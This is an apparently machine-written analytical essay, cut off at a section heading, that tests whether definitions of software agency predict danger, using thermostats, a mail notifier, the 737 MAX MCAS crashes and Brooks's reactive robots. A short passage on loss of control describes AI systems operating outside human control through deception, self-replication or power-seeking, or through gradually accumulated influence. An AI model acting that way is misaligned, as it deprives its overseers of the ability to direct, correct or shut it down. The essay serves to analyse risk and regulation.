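# Harmless Agents and Dangerous Non-Agents: Do the Classic Criteria of Agency Track Danger?

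## The classic criteria and what a counterexample would show

In computer science, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal, without a person directing each step. Robots fit this description, and so do programs that search the web or shop for a user. In recent years people have used the word mostly for language models (AI systems that generate text) with access to tools such as a web browser or an email account.

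The idea is older than those models. Artificial intelligence researchers paid little attention to building agents until the mid to late 1980s, and then many took up the subject. One consultancy, Ovum, forecast that the agent industry would be worth about US$3.5 billion by 2000. Confusion about the word grew with its popularity. In *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the field, the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) warned that "agent" could become a "noise" term unless researchers discussed what it meant. They and others published tests for telling agents from ordinary programs, now the classic criteria. The two most important are Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency and a definition by Stan Franklin and Art Graesser.

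The classic criteria were written to settle what the word "agent" means, not to find dangerous software. Regulators now have to find such software, and they are writing definitions that look much like the old ones. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an overview by an engineer at the CNIL, the French data protection authority, finds no universally accepted definition of an AI agent, but the definitions it compares from French and European institutions share three ideas: autonomy, reasoning towards a goal, and interaction with an environment. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper of February 2026, likewise collects the features that current definitions mention most often. If officials or companies use definitions like these to decide which systems to examine closely, it matters whether the criteria pick out the dangerous ones.

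### What counts as an agent

The weak notion of agency, which Wooldridge and Jennings thought relatively uncontentious, consists of four properties. An agent has autonomy, meaning it operates without direct intervention by people or other systems and has some control over its own actions and internal state. It has social ability, meaning it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language. It has reactivity, meaning it perceives its environment, which can be the physical world, a user at a screen, other agents or the internet, and responds in good time to changes there. It has pro-activeness, meaning it also takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal. Wooldridge and Jennings suggested picturing a background process, a program that keeps running unattended, with these four properties. They also described a stronger notion, on which researchers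 additionally design or describe the system in terms usually reserved for humans, such as belief, knowledge and intention.

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) wanted to distinguish agents more sharply from programs in general. They went through ten definitions and kept returning to a payroll program as a test case. They were unsure, for example, whether requiring agents to inhabit a "complex dynamic environment" would exclude it. They also asked whether a reader could stretch "some degree of independence", part of IBM's definition, to cover a payroll program, especially one that called itself on a certain day of the month.

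Franklin and Graesser define an agent as a system that is within an environment, senses and acts on that environment over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it later senses, and each of these conditions excludes some systems.

The environment comes first because a system is an agent only relative to an environment. Franklin and Graesser's example is a robot with only visual sensors, which is no longer an agent in a place without light. Sensing and acting mean that no one else has to supply the system's input or interpret and use its output. "Over time" means that the system keeps running once someone has started it, typically until it stops itself. Its "own agenda" can come from evolution, as in animals, or from a designer, as in software, so this requirement is weaker than it sounds. The last clause requires that what the system does now affects what it senses later.

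The payroll program fails two of these clauses. It arguably senses the world through its input, such as hours and salary rates, and acts on the world through its output, the payments. But its output does not normally affect what it senses later. A clerk's Friday payment does not change the hours it reads the following week. The program also does not run over time, because it runs once and then does nothing until someone calls it again. Franklin and Graesser thought that one or both of these conditions exclude most ordinary programs, however broadly one defines the environment. They held that a spell checker that runs on command inside a word processor is typically not an agent, while one that runs as a person types and corrects mistakes on the fly might well be. Both do the same task, so the task does not determine whether a program is an agent.

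The two definitions overlap, but Wooldridge and Jennings required agents to communicate, whereas Franklin and Graesser treated communication as optional and used it to mark out a subclass of agents. Franklin and Graesser required a system's actions to affect its later input, and Wooldridge and Jennings' weak notion does not. A system can therefore be an agent by one definition and not the other, so anyone classifying a system has to say which definition they are using.

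Russell and Norvig (1995) gave a much broader definition in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. For them a thing is an agent if someone can regard it as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors. Franklin and Graesser noted that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, then every program is an agent. Russell and Norvig accepted such cases. They described the square-root function on a calculator as a very simple agent, with keystrokes as perceptions and the displayed number as an action, and they called a clock a degenerate agent because it perceives nothing. But they meant the notion as a tool for analysing systems and denied that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. In a later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, they wrote that viewing a hand-held calculator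 as an agent would hardly help anyone understand it.

Wooldridge, who co-wrote the weak notion, later distinguished agents from intelligent agents. His textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, which is separate from Russell and Norvig's chapter of the same title, defines an agent as a computer system in some environment that can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. Any control system counts, even a thermostat, and so does xbiff, a program that watches a user's incoming email and changes an icon on the screen when there are unread messages. An intelligent agent must also be flexible, which for Wooldridge meant having reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability. Of the four properties in the weak notion, then, autonomy is enough for an agent, and the other three make the agent an intelligent one. The chapter gives payroll processing as an example of work for which an obedient,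 literal and unimaginative program is entirely acceptable.

### Strict and liberal readings

Wooldridge cautioned that the three properties of flexibility demand more than they seem to. If pro-activeness only means goal-directed behaviour, every procedure a programmer writes has it, because a procedure is a recipe for producing an intended effect. Even a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form that a machine can run, would qualify. Wooldridge objected that such a recipe is adequate only if nothing relevant changes while it runs and the goal stays worth reaching. A more demanding pro-activeness would have the system notice when either condition fails and respond. Similarly, millions of computers exchange information every day, but in his view exchanging bits is not really social ability, which involves negotiating and cooperating with others who have goals of their own.

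Autonomy also has a weaker and a stronger sense. Russell and Norvig acknowledged that people had come to use "autonomous" for something like "not under the immediate control of a human", but they called a system autonomous only to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. A program that looks up every response in a table its designer filled in has no autonomy in this stricter sense, even if it runs for years without supervision.

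Each criterion has a liberal and a strict reading. On the liberal reading, any behaviour that someone could describe as meeting the criterion counts, while the strict reading requires a substantive form of the property. The table gives both readings for the seven properties in the weak notion and the Franklin-Graesser definition combined, with sensing and acting treated as part of reactivity.

| Property | Liberal reading | Strict reading |
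|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It runs without a person at each step | Its own experience shapes what it does |
| Social ability | It exchanges data with people or programs | It negotiates or cooperates with parties that have their own goals |
| Reactivity | Its output depends on its input | It responds in time to changes that happen while it runs |
| Pro-activeness | It carries out a procedure that has a purpose | It takes the initiative, and changes course when a plan stops serving the goal |
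| Running over time | Something restarts it regularly | It runs continuously |
| Own agenda | A designer gave it a goal | It chooses among several ways to reach the goal |
| Effect on later input | Its output changes its later input by some route, however indirect | Its output normally changes its later input |

Franklin and Graesser were liberal about the agenda criterion and explicitly accepted goals that a designer supplies. They were stricter in requiring that an agent act over time and affect its later input.

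A well-known weakness of liberal readings is that they can fit all the facts about a system without adding to our understanding of it. Wooldridge and Jennings discussed an example by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who observed that one can coherently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent. On this description, the switch transmits current whenever it "believes" that we want current, and we tell it so by flicking it. Nothing in the switch's behaviour contradicts the description, but Shoham complained that it "does not buy us anything", because we already understand the switch in simpler, mechanical terms.

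The verdict also depends on a second choice that is easier to miss, the system boundary, which determines which parts count as the system being classified. With a modern AI product, the candidates include the model, the software around it, its users and the process that trained it. Franklin and Graesser's question about a payroll program that calls itself every month is about this boundary, because it concerns whether the timer belongs to the program.

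A toy program illustrates both choices. Suppose a library has a script that sends overdue notices. A scheduler, a separate program that starts other programs at set times, launches the script every morning at six. The script reads the table of loans, sends a fixed email to everyone with a late book, and exits after two seconds.

On its own, the script meets the whole weak notion under a liberal reading. It runs without help, it sends messages to people, its output depends on the loan table, and its purpose is to get the books back. Under a strict reading it meets no part of that notion. It learns nothing, negotiates with no one, and cannot react to a book that someone returns at five past six or detect that its emails are going to a dead address. The Franklin-Graesser definition excludes the script for the same reasons as the payroll program: it runs once, and it stops before any borrower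 can respond.

If we draw the boundary around the script and the scheduler together, the larger system runs day and night. Its emails lead some borrowers to return their books, the returns change the loan table, and the system reads the changed table the next morning. It now meets the Franklin-Graesser definition, though a strict reader could object that the scheduler, the part that runs all day, decides nothing about books. Read strictly, the weak notion still excludes it, because adding a scheduler does not make the program negotiate or change its plans. So although the library sends the same emails in every case, whether this program counts as an agent depends on how strictly we read the criteria under the weak notion, and on where we draw the boundary under the Franklin-Graesser definition.

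### Danger, and loss of control as one kind of it

Danger here means the expected harm from a system in the setting where it is used, whether the harm comes from malfunction, normal operation or misuse. Expected harm is the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all such outcomes.

danger = p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + …

Suppose one banking program has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of locking 50,000 customers out of their accounts for a day, and another locks out a single customer every week. The first causes an expected 50 lockouts a year and the second 52. On this measure they are about equally dangerous, even though only the first could cause a public crisis. People who give extra weight to rare disasters can set the severity of the large outcome higher than the headcount suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by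 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, likewise describes risk management as reducing the likelihood and severity of risks.

The phrase "where it is used" matters as much as the arithmetic. Franklin and Graesser held that a system is an agent only relative to an environment, and danger also depends on the environment. A program that estimates drug doses is harmless in a classroom exercise but may kill patients on a hospital ward.

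The definition of danger should include all three categories of risk in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In one clinical study that the report cites, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after some months of working with AI support. Nobody attacked the system, and the harm did not depend on a fault, so a definition that counted only faults and attacks would leave this case out.

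Loss of control is the danger that a system pursues ends its operators do not want and cannot be stopped in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies it as a malfunction and defines it as scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition for planning emergency responses. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models defines the risk more broadly, as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). The Code lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources.

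Loss of control needs to be distinguished from danger in general because it is the danger most closely tied to agency. A system must pursue ends in order to pursue unwanted ones, so if "danger" simply meant loss of control, it would be true almost by definition that only agents, or things very like them, are dangerous, and there would be little left to investigate. Franklin and Graesser touched on control in passing, remarking that a human can pull the plug on an agent, "but not always", and that a user may be unable to recall a mobile agent, one that moves between computers on the internet.

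Even here, danger is less closely tied to agency than it first appears. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports early signs that highly autonomous, general-purpose, goal-directed systems are an imminent concern. It also allows for a slower route, in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, and this may not require any single system to have an agenda of its own.

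### Three claims to test

People who connect agency with danger may mean any of three claims, and different evidence bears on each. In this section, a system is dangerous if its expected harm is high enough to warrant special precautions. The exact threshold doesn't matter for cases far from it.

The sufficiency claim (S) is that every system that meets the criteria is dangerous. The necessity claim (N) is the converse, that every dangerous system meets the criteria. The raising claim (R) is that meeting the criteria makes a system more dangerous, other things equal. Either S or N can be false while the other is true.

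S and N are claims about every system, so a single harmless agent would refute S and a single dangerous non-agent would refute N.

R, by contrast, is the claim that among systems alike in everything else that matters, such as what they can do, where they run and who uses them, those that meet the criteria tend to carry more expected harm. Neither a harmless agent nor a dangerous non-agent refutes R, just as smoking raises the risk of lung cancer even though some smokers never get the disease and some people who have never smoked do. An agent may be harmless for reasons unrelated to agency, such as controlling only a radiator. Testing R requires holding other things equal, or finding a reason to expect what would happen if they were equal.

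R also has the most plausible argument behind it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) presents this argument using the example of driverless taxis. A passenger cannot specify every action on the way to a destination, and the car has to avoid accidents without time to consult a person, so it needs considerable autonomy. That autonomy reduces human control and oversight, and less oversight brings new risks. Someone can accept this argument and still reject both S and N.

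Whether something is a counterexample to S or N depends on whether it counts as an agent, and the strict and liberal readings can disagree about that. Someone defending S against a harmless agent can adopt a strict reading and reply that the thing was never really an agent. Someone defending N against a dangerous non-agent can adopt a liberal reading, or widen the system boundary, and reply that it was an agent all along. Each reply is reasonable alone, but nobody can use both at once, because a strict reading shrinks the class of agents, which helps S but exposes N to more counterexamples, and a liberal reading does the opposite. Russell and Norvig's definition, as Franklin and Graesser understood it, is the liberal extreme and makes every program an agent. N is then true of all software but useless, since checking all the agents would mean checking every program.

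This suggests that the best evidence against S is a harmless system that meets the criteria even on a strict reading, and the best evidence against N is a dangerous system that fails them even on a liberal one. A case that works on only one reading is weaker evidence, though it still shows that the claim is false on that reading. Anyone who scores a case has to decide what counts as part of the system before looking at the harm. Otherwise it is too easy to include the payroll department, the managers and the bank only after something has gone wrong.

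Of the two universal claims, N matters more in practice. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 systems to consider and staff for about 100 detailed reviews. Exactly 100 of the systems meet the criteria, and 20 of the 1,000 are dangerous, including 12 of the agents. If the regulator reviews only agents, 88 of its reviews go to systems that aren't dangerous, which wastes time and money because S is false. Because N is also false, no one examines the other 8 dangerous systems. The regulator can see its wasted reviews and adjust, but it learns about the dangerous systems it missed only when they do harm.

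The numbers are invented, but such a screen would be easy to build from existing definitions. According to Darous, the European Commission describes AI agents as systems that must be able to process information from their environment and, on that basis, take actions that may influence it. That definition is broad and close to Russell and Norvig's. The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, uses a narrower one that ties AI agents to language models. A screen based on it would miss every system without a language model, however much damage the system could do. Darous also notes that the main European laws on data protection and AI already apply to agentic systems, so in Europe an agency test would add to existing rules rather than replace them. But people could still overlook dangerous systems wherever they use agency to decide what gets attention. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a comparison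 of regulatory frameworks for agentic AI across four continents, argues that the technology is developing faster than the law, and describes the problem as structural and recurrent. A definition can also create a gap, because a developer whose product doesn't count as an agent has no obligations under a rule that covers only agents.

To keep the comparison fair, every case below, from heating controls to trading software, is judged on the same seven properties. Each verdict is given under a stated boundary for the system, with both readings where they disagree. The harm the system does or could do is described separately.

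## Thermostats and other simple controllers

### How a thermostat and a mail notifier work

The thermostat is the usual example of a very simple agent, and Wooldridge uses it too, though he calls it overused. His thermostat has one sensor in the room, which signals either that the temperature is too low or that it is OK. One rule turns the heating on if the signal is "too low", and another turns it off if the signal is "OK". These rules are usually built into electro-mechanical hardware, so a thermostat may contain no software.

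A thermostat with only one threshold would switch the heating on or off whenever the temperature drifted a fraction of a degree across it. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy describes a more practical version, which turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heating as it is.

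Suppose someone sets this thermostat to 20°C, in a room that warms by 0.1°C a minute with the heating on and cools by 0.05°C a minute with it off. One cycle takes an hour:

| Time | Room temperature | What the thermostat does | What the room does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 19°C | Turns the heating on | Warms |
| 18:10 | 20°C | Leaves the heating on | Warms |
| 18:20 | 21°C | Turns the heating off | Cools |
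| 18:40 | 20°C | Leaves the heating off | Cools |
| 19:00 | 19°C | Turns the heating on | Warms, and the cycle repeats |

This is negative feedback. The heating warms the room, and the warmth switches the heating off, so each action removes the condition that triggered it. (In positive feedback, which matters for trading systems, each action strengthens its own trigger.) As long as the loop works, the temperature stays between 19°C and 21°C without anyone watching it.

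A thermostat cannot detect when its control loop has failed. Wooldridge noted that turning on the heater may have no effect if the door is open. The sensor then keeps signalling "too low", and the heating stays on all night. When the upstairs rooms in McCarthy's own house were too hot, he first wondered whether one of the thermostats had a wrong reading. Both were working properly, but a valve had stuck when the controller tried to shut off the hot water. McCarthy concluded that a more advanced system would know whether its actions had succeeded, report failures and adapt to them.

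Wooldridge's second example is xbiff, a mail notifier whose decisions are as simple as the thermostat's. It is a daemon, a program that runs in the background, monitors some part of a computer and acts to change it. Unlike a thermostat, xbiff operates in a software environment. It gets information by running system programs, such as the command that lists files, and acts by changing the icon that tells the user about unread messages.

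### Scoring the two

The thermostat system here includes the sensor, the rules and the switch, but not the boiler. The xbiff system includes only the program.

A thermostat meets every clause of the Franklin-Graesser definition. It is part of a room, it senses the temperature and acts on it for as long as it has power, and its actions change what it senses next. Its agenda is to keep the temperature within a range. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, described this agenda as a single drive hardwired by the designer, and observed that one variable, the temperature, is enough to describe the thermostat's whole environment.

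It is less clear that xbiff meets the definition. Changing an icon does nothing to a mailbox, so xbiff affects its later input only if the user notices the icon and reads the mail. The icon is also useless until someone looks at it, whereas an agent's output is not supposed to need an interpreter. But the user usually does look and read the mail, and xbiff then senses that the unread messages are gone. On a liberal reading, xbiff meets the definition too.

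Both systems meet the weak notion of agency only on a liberal reading. They run without supervision, exchange signals with people or machines (a thermostat has a dial and a wire to the boiler), respond to their surroundings, and were built for a purpose. On a strict reading they meet only the reactivity criterion, because they respond promptly to changes while they run. Neither learns from experience, negotiates with anyone, or tries another method when the first one fails. Wooldridge classed both as agents, but not yet as intelligent ones.

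### Does the thermostat refute the definitions?

A natural objection is that a definition must be wrong if it puts a thermostat in the same class as a person. Wooldridge conceded that we do not usually think of thermostats as agents. If the definitions were meant to capture the ordinary meaning of "agent", the thermostat is strong evidence that they failed.

Franklin and Graesser raised the objection themselves and accepted that a thermostat counts as an agent under their definition. They placed humans, with many senses and conflicting drives, at the high end of agency. They placed the thermostat at the low end because it can detect very little, can do only one thing, and has an "absurdly simple" control structure. A bacterium also qualifies as an agent. They wrote, "Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes", and regarded this as a risk of proposing any definition. They admitted that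 the class of agents was probably too large to be useful and expected researchers to divide it into smaller ones. A thermostat fits one of the smaller classes they took from the researcher José Brustoloni, "regulation agents", which react to each input as it arrives and neither plan nor learn.

Franklin and Graesser's reply conflicts with their claim that every agent under their definition is goal-oriented. They explained this as meaning that the agent "does not simply act in response to the environment", but a thermostat does only that. They would have to weaken the explanation or stop counting the thermostat as an agent.

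Franklin later gave a more principled reason for keeping it. A hammer changes its environment, he argued, but only as the instrument of a carpenter, and a car is likewise the instrument of its driver. He grouped payroll programs with hammers and cars because the user acts through them, whereas a thermostat acts to maintain a temperature range. This distinction is clear, but it oddly makes the thermostat an actor and the more dangerous car a tool.

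McCarthy said much more about thermostats than either definition requires. He ascribed three beliefs to his thermostat (that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information that it would express about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. For thermostats, he claimed legitimacy and only a modest benefit, which is that the same description fits them all even though they measure temperature in many different ways. He admitted that nobody needs this description to understand a thermostat, and that he was defending it partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy.

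In a passage that appears in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), the philosopher John Searle called McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs his favourite among the exaggerated claims people make for digital computers. Searle once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy listed the same three. The story is a weak argument against McCarthy, because he never claimed that a thermostat has a mental life. He said that it need not understand the concept of "too cold" and that it has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo.

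The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a more careful defence in *True Believers* (1981). He described the "intentional stance", which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On his view, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really is a believer. He saw that this definition might count everything as a believer, even the lectern in his lecture room, which could be said to want to stay at the centre of the civilised world and to believe it is already there. Dennett excluded the lectern because treating it this way predicts nothing we didn't already know. He accepted the thermostat as an extreme case of a believer, and saw "no magic moment" between a simple thermostat and a system that really represents the world around it. He described a gradual progression from simple thermostats to ones with more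 senses and more ways to act, then to robots, and eventually to people.

Shoham's light switch, described as a "cooperative agent" that transmits current when it believes we want it to, is the counterpart to the lectern. Shoham agreed with McCarthy and Dennett that we can describe anything in mental terms, but *Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993) sets three conditions for doing so responsibly: there must be a precise theory of the mental term, the machine must obey that theory, and the theory must play a nontrivial role in analysing or designing the machine. A light switch fails the third condition because the mental description tells us nothing new about it. Computer networks can meet all three conditions. Researchers used a formal logic of what one processor "knows" about another to prove properties of the rules by which the processors communicate. They could have done without the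 logic in principle, but the proofs would have become complicated and hard to follow.

Two other tests would exclude the thermostat more firmly. Wooldridge and Jennings suggested that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. Wooldridge's two rules are simpler than any account of what a thermostat believes, so it would not qualify. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, so "it wants food" describes a pattern that a chemical explanation does not. A thermostat has one kind of input and one switch, and a single mechanical explanation covers everything it does.

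These tests match our intuitions better than the original definitions do, but they have a serious drawback for finding dangerous systems. They measure how much a mental description adds to a mechanical one, and a machine with two rules that anyone can understand may still be connected to something deadly. Dennett noted that a homeowner may find it handy to think about a thermostat's beliefs while an engineer has no need to. He insisted that whether this strategy succeeds is an objective fact, but it is a fact about prediction and has no direct connection to harm.

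Dennett argued that a thermostat has no real concept of heat. He pointed out that the same control mechanism, without any internal change, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other input and output devices.

### MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was a function in the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. Boeing intended it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was pointing too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. When the angle was high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

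In outline, MCAS is a thermostat for the angle of attack, with a sensor, a threshold and one corrective action. When the sensor works, the loop is negative feedback, because lowering the nose reduces the angle that triggered the command. But at the time of the crashes, MCAS relied on a single sensor, according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24's account of the second crash. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally, and it would do so again if the reading stayed high.

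This happened twice within five months. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. The aircraft was about two months old. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, it had technical problems on a flight the night before, but the airline returned it to service in the morning. Investigators found early on that one falsely high sensor reading could trigger repeated automatic nose-down commands. The same fault could set off a stall warning and alerts that the aircraft's instruments disagreed about its speed, altitude and angle of attack. The aircraft could therefore detect a conflict between its sensors while MCAS kept acting on one of them.

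The second crash was on 10 March 2019. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records that the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had just taken off for Nairobi when they reported a flight control problem, shortly before air traffic controllers lost contact. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

The official investigations agree about the role of MCAS but differ about what else mattered. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) contains the Indonesian investigators' findings, which Creedy summarised as a combination of design and certification failings, poor maintenance and pilot errors. The investigators' analysis covers the assumptions made in certifying MCAS, including how quickly a crew would recognise and react to a malfunction.

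Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau placed the blame more narrowly, giving a single probable cause in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), which Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* reproduces. False sensor input led MCAS to command the nose down repeatedly, the crew could not recover, and near the ground the aircraft was descending at 33,000 feet per minute, or about 600 km/h. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* criticised the investigators for neglecting the pilots' role.

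The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also objected. It concluded that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane, the part that moves with the airflow. It noted that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every airline flying the 737 MAX four months before the Ethiopian crash, and it wanted the report to include the crew's handling of the emergency as a cause. These objections concern why the sensor failed and whether the pilots could have saved the aircraft. They do not change the basic sequence, in which a false reading led a simple controller to repeat the wrong action.

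McCarthy ascribed beliefs to machines partly because a person can often diagnose a fault as a false belief before looking at the details of the mechanism. This way of talking is useful here. Flightradar24 wrote that the bad data caused the aircraft to "believe" that its angle of attack was much higher than it was. This is shorthand, but it correctly places the fault in the input, since the rule worked as its designers had written it.

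### The same score for both

Wooldridge's chapter describes control systems as agents. His more complex examples include nuclear reactor control and fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. MCAS was only one function in an aircraft's software, but it was plainly a control system, so it would count as an agent too.

The table gives scores for all three systems on the seven properties. For MCAS, the boundary includes the software function and its sensor, but not the pilots, the airline or Boeing.

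| Property | Thermostat | xbiff | MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only |
| Social ability | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only |
| Reactivity | Both readings | Both readings | Both readings |
| Pro-activeness | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only |
| Running over time | Both readings | Both readings | Both readings, during flight |
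| Own agenda | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only | Liberal reading only |
| Effect on later input | Both readings | Liberal reading only | Both readings, if the sensor works |

The thermostat and MCAS differ only in the last row. If the NTSB was right that the Ethiopian aircraft's sensor had lost its vane, then lowering the nose could no longer reliably lower the sensor's reading, and the feedback loop was broken. Like Franklin and Graesser's robot in the dark, MCAS was then less of an agent on that fatal flight than on the flights where it worked.

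Wooldridge opened his chapter by warning that a program that meets a situation its designer did not anticipate may cause a system crash at best and "multiple loss of life at worst". He used this to argue for building systems that can decide for themselves what to do. A version of MCAS that noticed its commands weren't having the expected effect, and stopped, would have scored higher on the criteria, including the strict form of pro-activeness, and would probably have been safer.

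The thermostat and MCAS have similar scores, but their faults can cause very different amounts of harm. If a thermostat's sensor stuck at 15°C, the heating would run continuously and the room would become unpleasantly hot until someone opened a window or switched off the boiler. The equivalent fault in MCAS put an airliner into a dive within minutes of take-off.

The thermostat and MCAS are a problem for the view that agency and danger go together. Both are agents on the Franklin-Graesser definition, or on a liberal reading of the weak notion. The thermostat is then a harmless agent, so agency is not sufficient for danger. A strict reading of the weak notion excludes the thermostat, but it also excludes MCAS, which is then a dangerous non-agent, so agency is not necessary for danger.

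## Reactive robots, mail filters and shopping agents of the 1990s

The robots and programs that researchers of the 1990s called agents are stronger counterexamples than the thermostat to the claim that every agent is dangerous, because the thermostat meets most of the criteria only on a liberal reading. Franklin and Graesser used one of these robots, Herbert, as a model case when they wrote their definition. Some of the programs learned from experience and acted without waiting for a command, as the strict readings require.

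### Robots built in layers

In the 1980s most designers of mobile robots divided the control system into a chain of stages. The first processed the sensor data, the next used it to build a model of the surroundings, and later stages planned a route, carried out the plan and drove the motors. Rodney Brooks of MIT objected that a robot designed this way cannot do anything until every stage exists. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986) he proposed building the control system out of complete behaviours instead, a design he called a subsumption architecture.

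Brooks listed eight levels of competence. At level 0 the robot avoids touching things, at level 1 it wanders about, and at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable. At level 3 it builds maps and plans routes, and at level 4 it notices changes in its surroundings. At levels 5 to 7 the robot would reason about objects, make plans to change the world, and predict how objects behave. The builder starts with level 0, tests it thoroughly and then never alters it. Each new layer goes on top, and the layers below keep running without any information about it.

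Each layer consists of small modules joined by wires. A module in a higher layer can inhibit a lower module, blocking the messages it sends out, or suppress it, replacing the messages it receives with the higher module's own. In most of Brooks's robots, a clock ticked every 0.04 seconds and each interference lasted two ticks, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stopped, the lower layer would regain control in about a tenth of a second.

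In Brooks (1990), *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, the first example is a robot named Allen, which had three layers:

- The first layer kept Allen away from obstacles. It treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, and the force weakened with the square of the distance, so something one metre away pushed four times as hard as something two metres away. Allen moved in the direction of the combined push. A separate reflex stopped it if anything was directly in front while it was moving forward.
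- The second layer picked a random direction about every ten seconds and added it to the push from the obstacles. The stopping reflex worked as before.
- The third layer looked for distant places and steered towards them, overriding the random direction. Since the first layer could still push Allen off course, the third layer had to measure from the wheels how far the robot had really travelled, and correct the heading.

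This design addresses dependence on a single sensor, a weakness in MCAS that contributed to the 737 MAX crashes. Brooks's 1986 design rules required a robot to keep working when one or more of its sensors failed or gave false readings, and in Allen no later layer could disable the reflex that prevented collisions. These aims and design choices did not prove that the robots were safe. Brooks admitted that useful overall behaviour emerges from the interaction of simple parts but is not guaranteed.

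### Herbert

Herbert was a more ambitious robot with an arm, 30 infrared sensors for detecting nearby obstacles, and a laser scanner that measured distances up to about 12 feet ahead. It wandered the offices of the MIT laboratory and removed empty soda cans from people's desks.

No part of Herbert directed this sequence. One set of modules moved the robot along walls and around obstacles. When the laser scanner picked up a shape like a soda can, another module drove the robot until its arm was in front of the can. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and started moving the arm once the wheels had stopped, without any signal from the driving module. The arm searched with its own sensors until its two fingers were on either side of the can. The can then broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which triggered a reflex that closed the hand, and the closed hand caused the arm to pull back.

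Brooks described this as using the world as a means of communication, since each module reacted to what the others had physically done. This made Herbert flexible: if a person put a can in its hand, the arm would retract just as if the robot had found the can itself. Herbert also had no internal expectation of what should happen next. McCarthy wanted a controller that would know whether its actions had succeeded, and Herbert achieved something similar without that knowledge by responding to the current situation.

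Herbert meets the Franklin-Graesser definition. It moves through an environment, senses and changes it, keeps running, and affects what it will sense later by taking cans from the desk. Only the clause about its own agenda is open to question. Brooks wrote that apparently goal-directed behaviour in his robots came from simpler behaviours that had no goals. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of his ideas, quotes him rejecting "explicit representations of goals within the machine". But Franklin and Graesser accept a designer's goal, even if the machine stores no description of it. The answer is less clear on the strict reading, because although a network inside Herbert selects which module drives the motors, nothing compares the options as ways of getting a can.

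The definitions differ more sharply on social ability. Herbert has no language for communicating with people or other robots, and even its own modules exchange no messages. A very generous reader could count handing it a can as communication, but on a strict reading Herbert has no social ability. The weak notion, read that way, therefore excludes a robot that roams an office taking things from desks, while Franklin and Graesser's definition includes it.

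Franklin and Graesser also counted each of Herbert's layers as an agent, because each one senses and acts to perform its own task. Jonathan Connell, who programmed Herbert, similarly calls the parts of its control system agents in his report, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*. So Herbert is one agent or more than a dozen, depending on where we draw the system boundary. Its arm can reach the same cans either way, so we can't judge how much harm a system can do by counting its agents.

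Herbert could have bumped into someone, knocked over a cup or carried off a drink that someone hadn't finished. Its hand closed by reflex on anything that broke the beam. But it worked in one building, among people who could step in front of it or take the can back.

### Maxims, a mail agent that learned from its user

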